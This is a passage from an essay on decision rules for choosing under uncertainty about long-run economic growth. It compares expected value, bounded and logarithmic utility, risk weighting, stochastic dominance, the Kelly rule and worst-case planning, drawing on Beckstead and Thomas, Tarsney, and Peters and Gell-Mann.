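However, Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory doesn't prevent recklessness. The weight of a small chance is still above zero, so a large enough payoff can outweigh anything if utility has no upper limit. In the running example, squaring the probabilities means the fast hypothesis overtakes the 3% hypothesis in year 32 instead of year 16. By year 60, the fast hypothesis again supplies nearly all of the total.

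### Bounded utility

The remaining way to reject the devil's trades is to put an upper limit on value. One simple utility function is

u(x) = x/(x + B)

where x is the index and B is the level at which utility reaches half its maximum. The 1% hypothesis can then never contribute more than 1% of the maximum, however fast it grows.

This explains why a person might stop trading. Once a payoff is close to the limit, multiplying it by ten adds almost no value, so even a tiny extra risk isn't worth taking. The table compares this rule with the others by showing the guaranteed index level that the forecaster would find exactly as good as her mixture under each rule.

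| Decision rule | Year 30 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 83 | 657,000 |
| Ignoring probabilities below one in a million | 83 | 657,000 |
| Trimming 0.1% from each tail | 75 | 592,000 |
| Trimming 1% from each tail | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 2.9 | 6,570 |
| Bounded utility, B = 10,000 | 47 | 106 |
| Bounded utility, B = 100 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Logarithmic utility | 2.4 | 5.6 |

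Bounded utility makes a large difference only once the index under fast growth is well above B. With B at 10,000, the fast hypothesis still accounts for most of the result in year 30. The forecaster therefore needs a reason for the limit she chooses, just as she did for the ceiling on growth.

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so someone who uses it is still reckless in principle and would trade a certain doubling for a one in a million chance of more than a million doublings. But exponential growth adds doublings at a steady rate, so a hypothesis with 1% credence would have to predict growth of more than 257% a year to contribute more to expected utility than the other two hypotheses combined.

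### Costs of a limit on value

Beckstead and Thomas use a coin toss to show what a limit on value implies. One option gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, the first option is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs the additional happy years.

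A limit also makes choices depend on things that nobody can change. Suppose a planner with B = 100 can create either 40 points of value for certain or 100 points with probability one half. If the world contains nothing else of value, the certain 40 points are better, with a utility of 0.286 compared with an expected utility of 0.25 for the gamble. If a distant galaxy already contains 10,000 points of value, the gamble is better, so the planner would need to know how much value exists elsewhere before choosing.

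Bounded utility can even encourage a different kind of long shot. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia believe their history has been extremely good, but can't rule out an unlikely conspiracy theory that it was terrible. If the history was good, the total value is already near its limit, so a benefit for everyone adds almost nothing. A benefit for a few people that arrives only if the conspiracy theory is true may therefore have higher expected utility.

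These objections are much stronger when the utility function describes the number of lives saved than when it describes one person's money, since most people do value additional money less as they get richer.

Someone who is unsure whether value has a limit faces a familiar problem. If they treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, their overall utility function is a weighted sum of the candidates:

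u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

A weighted average of decision rules is unbounded if any rule with positive weight is unbounded. The most extreme rule eventually dominates, as the most extreme model does in an average over growth models. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any credence in a reckless theory makes a person reckless. They mention that a person could avoid this by following only the theory they find most credible, but this would ignore a theory with 49% credence if another had 51%.

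### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes that people have to reject an option only when another stochastically dominates it, which is a weaker requirement than maximising expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level.

This rule seems too permissive at first. Suppose a contract pays one dollar per index point in year 30, and the alternative is a certain $50. The contract has a 99% chance of paying less than $3, but only the contract could pay $1,000. Neither option dominates the other, so the forecaster may choose either. The contract dominates a certain payment only if that payment is at most $1.35, which is the least the contract can pay.

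Tarsney observes that other uncertainties can change this. He gives the example of a young woman choosing a retirement fund. She cares about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on the uncertain value of everything else she owns. If that background uncertainty is large enough, an option with a higher expected value can dominate one that it wouldn't dominate in isolation.

Suppose the buyer's other wealth follows a symmetric distribution with exponential tails and an average deviation of b dollars from its centre. The contract dominates a certain payment s if

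Σ p e^(−v/b) ≤ e^(−s/b)

where v is what the contract pays under each hypothesis. This gives the following results:

| Average deviation of other wealth, b | Largest certain payment that the contract dominates |
|---|---|
| $0 | $1.35 |
| $100 | $3.24 |
| $1,000 | $12.28 |
| $10,000 | $57.90 |
| $100,000 | $80.10 |

With enough background uncertainty, a buyer must prefer the contract to almost any certain payment below its expected value of $83. But however large a prize is, a chance p of winning it adds only about b × p to the certain payment that the contract dominates. For a one in 10¹⁵ chance of any prize to dominate a certain dollar, b would have to be about 10¹⁵ dollars. Tarsney's rule can therefore require people to take many ordinary gambles with a high expected value and still let them refuse Pascal's mugger.

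The shape of the background uncertainty matters as well as its size. If the buyer's other wealth is normally distributed, the contract never dominates a payment above $1.35, however wide the distribution, because the chance of ending up extremely poor is always higher with the contract.

Tarsney also assumes that the background is independent of the option's own payoff. This is reasonable for a small bet on a coin flip, but doubtful for a bet on world growth. If the economy grows at 30% a year, the contract pays more and the buyer's other wealth is probably larger too, so the table no longer applies. The same problem arises for someone who cares about the total value in the world.

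Even where the assumption holds, what a person must choose depends on uncertainty about distant things, as it does with bounded utility. Tarsney accepts and defends this dependence.

Tarsney (2023) later argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that a general refusal of long shots conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences are never circular, that people respect a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome could be better or worse. His earlier rule permits such a refusal but doesn't require it.

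### The Kelly rule and time averages

Another objection to expected value comes from repeated bets. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, consider a fair coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Average wealth after one toss is 1.05 times the starting amount (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6).

If the player stakes everything on every toss, however, one head and one tail multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, a loss of about 5.1% a round. After 100 rounds, the mean is 132 times the starting wealth, but the typical result is about 0.5% of it, and the player has a 14% chance of being ahead.

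Peters and Gell-Mann argue that an individual should care about growth over time. An average over many parallel players matters to someone who can share winnings with them, but one person experiences only a single sequence of tosses. Over a long sequence, the growth rate of the player's wealth per toss almost certainly approaches the expected change in the logarithm of wealth per toss.

The Kelly rule maximises this long-run growth rate by choosing what fraction of wealth to stake each time. If the player stakes a fraction f, the rate per round is

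½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

Typical wealth grows fastest when f is 0.25. Each toss then multiplies wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and typical wealth grows by 0.6% a round. At f = 0.5 it doesn't grow, and above that it shrinks.

Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, recounts proofs that a Kelly bettor eventually outperforms anyone using an essentially different strategy. Someone who maximises expected wealth would accept this but reply that the rare histories in which their own strategy wins are valuable enough to compensate.

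Harwood applies the same bet to the population of a planet. As in the simulated animal populations described earlier, the mean population size grows while almost every population dies out. This makes geometric averaging, which is equivalent to the Kelly rule here, look sensible.

The Kelly rule, which maximizes the geometric average of outcomes, gives odd results when extinction is possible in a single step. The geometric average multiplies the outcomes together, each raised to the power of its probability, so any chance of a zero outcome makes the whole average zero. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as a 99% chance. Harwood shows that geometric and ordinary averages give nearly the same advice when the possible gains and losses are small relative to the total. A small donor who wants to improve the whole world therefore has little reason to use the Kelly rule for a gamble whose possible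 effects are small on that scale.

### Why one unknown growth rate is different

The argument for time averages needs many independent rounds with the same probabilities. A growth rate drawn at random every year would meet this condition, but the forecaster's unknown rate stays fixed. Because there is only one draw, good and bad luck cannot balance out, however long she waits.

Peters and Gell-Mann accept that their method gives little insight into one-time gambles. They think such gambles are rare, because most results affect what a person can do next. An unknown growth rate affects everything that comes next, but it still isn't a series of independent draws.

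The forecaster may still use logarithmic utility if she thinks every doubling of the index is equally valuable, but the failure of the 50–40 bet doesn't support that claim about value. In that bet, repeated shocks can ruin most players while the mean keeps growing. In her case, the fast hypothesis could raise the mean without making anyone poorer under the other two.

### Splitting resources between hypotheses

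A person can also divide a budget among the hypotheses instead of combining them into one average. Suppose a donor gives a share w of the budget to projects that are useful under only one growth hypothesis. Each dollar spent on them does m units of good if that hypothesis is true.

A donor who maximises the expected amount of good puts everything into the projects with the highest p × m. If m is proportional to the index in year 30, the fast hypothesis gets the whole budget. If the donor instead maximises the expected logarithm of the good done, the quantity to maximise is

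Σ p ln(wm) = Σ p ln w + Σ p ln m

The last term doesn't depend on how the donor divides the budget, and the other term is largest when every w equals p. The donor should therefore split the money 20%, 79% and 1%, whatever the size of the payoffs. This is a form of the Kelly rule, and it keeps the fast hypothesis from dominating the allocation.

Diminishing returns within each set of projects don't have the same effect. If the good done under a hypothesis is m × ln w plus a constant, maximising its expected value gives each hypothesis a share proportional to p × m. The fast hypothesis gets 97%, the same as its share of the mean index. To split the budget in proportion to credence, the donor must believe that the same proportional success matters no more under fast growth than under slow growth.

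Limiting the weight of small probabilities may be reasonable for a foundation whose members disagree and want a fair say. It is harder to defend for one person who thinks a dollar would do 3,000 times as much good if growth is fast.

### Actions that do tolerably well under every hypothesis

A planner can also look for an action that never does very badly. Suppose a city compares three plans for the next 30 years. The table gives each plan's result as a percentage of the best possible result under each hypothesis.

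| Plan | 1% growth | 3% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow growth | 100% | 95% | 10% |
| Designed for fast growth | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Flexible | 85% | 90% | 60% |

If the stakes are proportional to the index, the plan designed for fast growth has the highest expected value, even though it does badly under the two hypotheses that together have 99% of the credence. A planner who wants the best worst-case result picks the flexible plan, which achieves at least 60% under every hypothesis.

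Sometimes one action is close to the best under every hypothesis, so the planner doesn't have to choose a decision rule. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, helping civilisation survive and flourish is valuable if the future is large but finite, and is probably also the best preparation for an infinite payoff, since later generations would be better placed to achieve one. They warn that these goals may later conflict, for example in a choice between a utopia and research into infinite value.

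When no such action exists, the choice depends on which hypotheses the planner includes. Suppose someone adds growth of 60% a year, with a credence of one in a billion. In that case, the flexible plan achieves only 5% of the best result, and the plan designed for fast growth achieves 45%. If the fast-growth plan's worst result is now the highest of any plan's, the planner has to switch to it. Looking only at worst results gives a hypothesis with almost no credence as much influence as one with 79%. To prevent this, the planner has to decide how likely a hypothesis must be before it counts, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.
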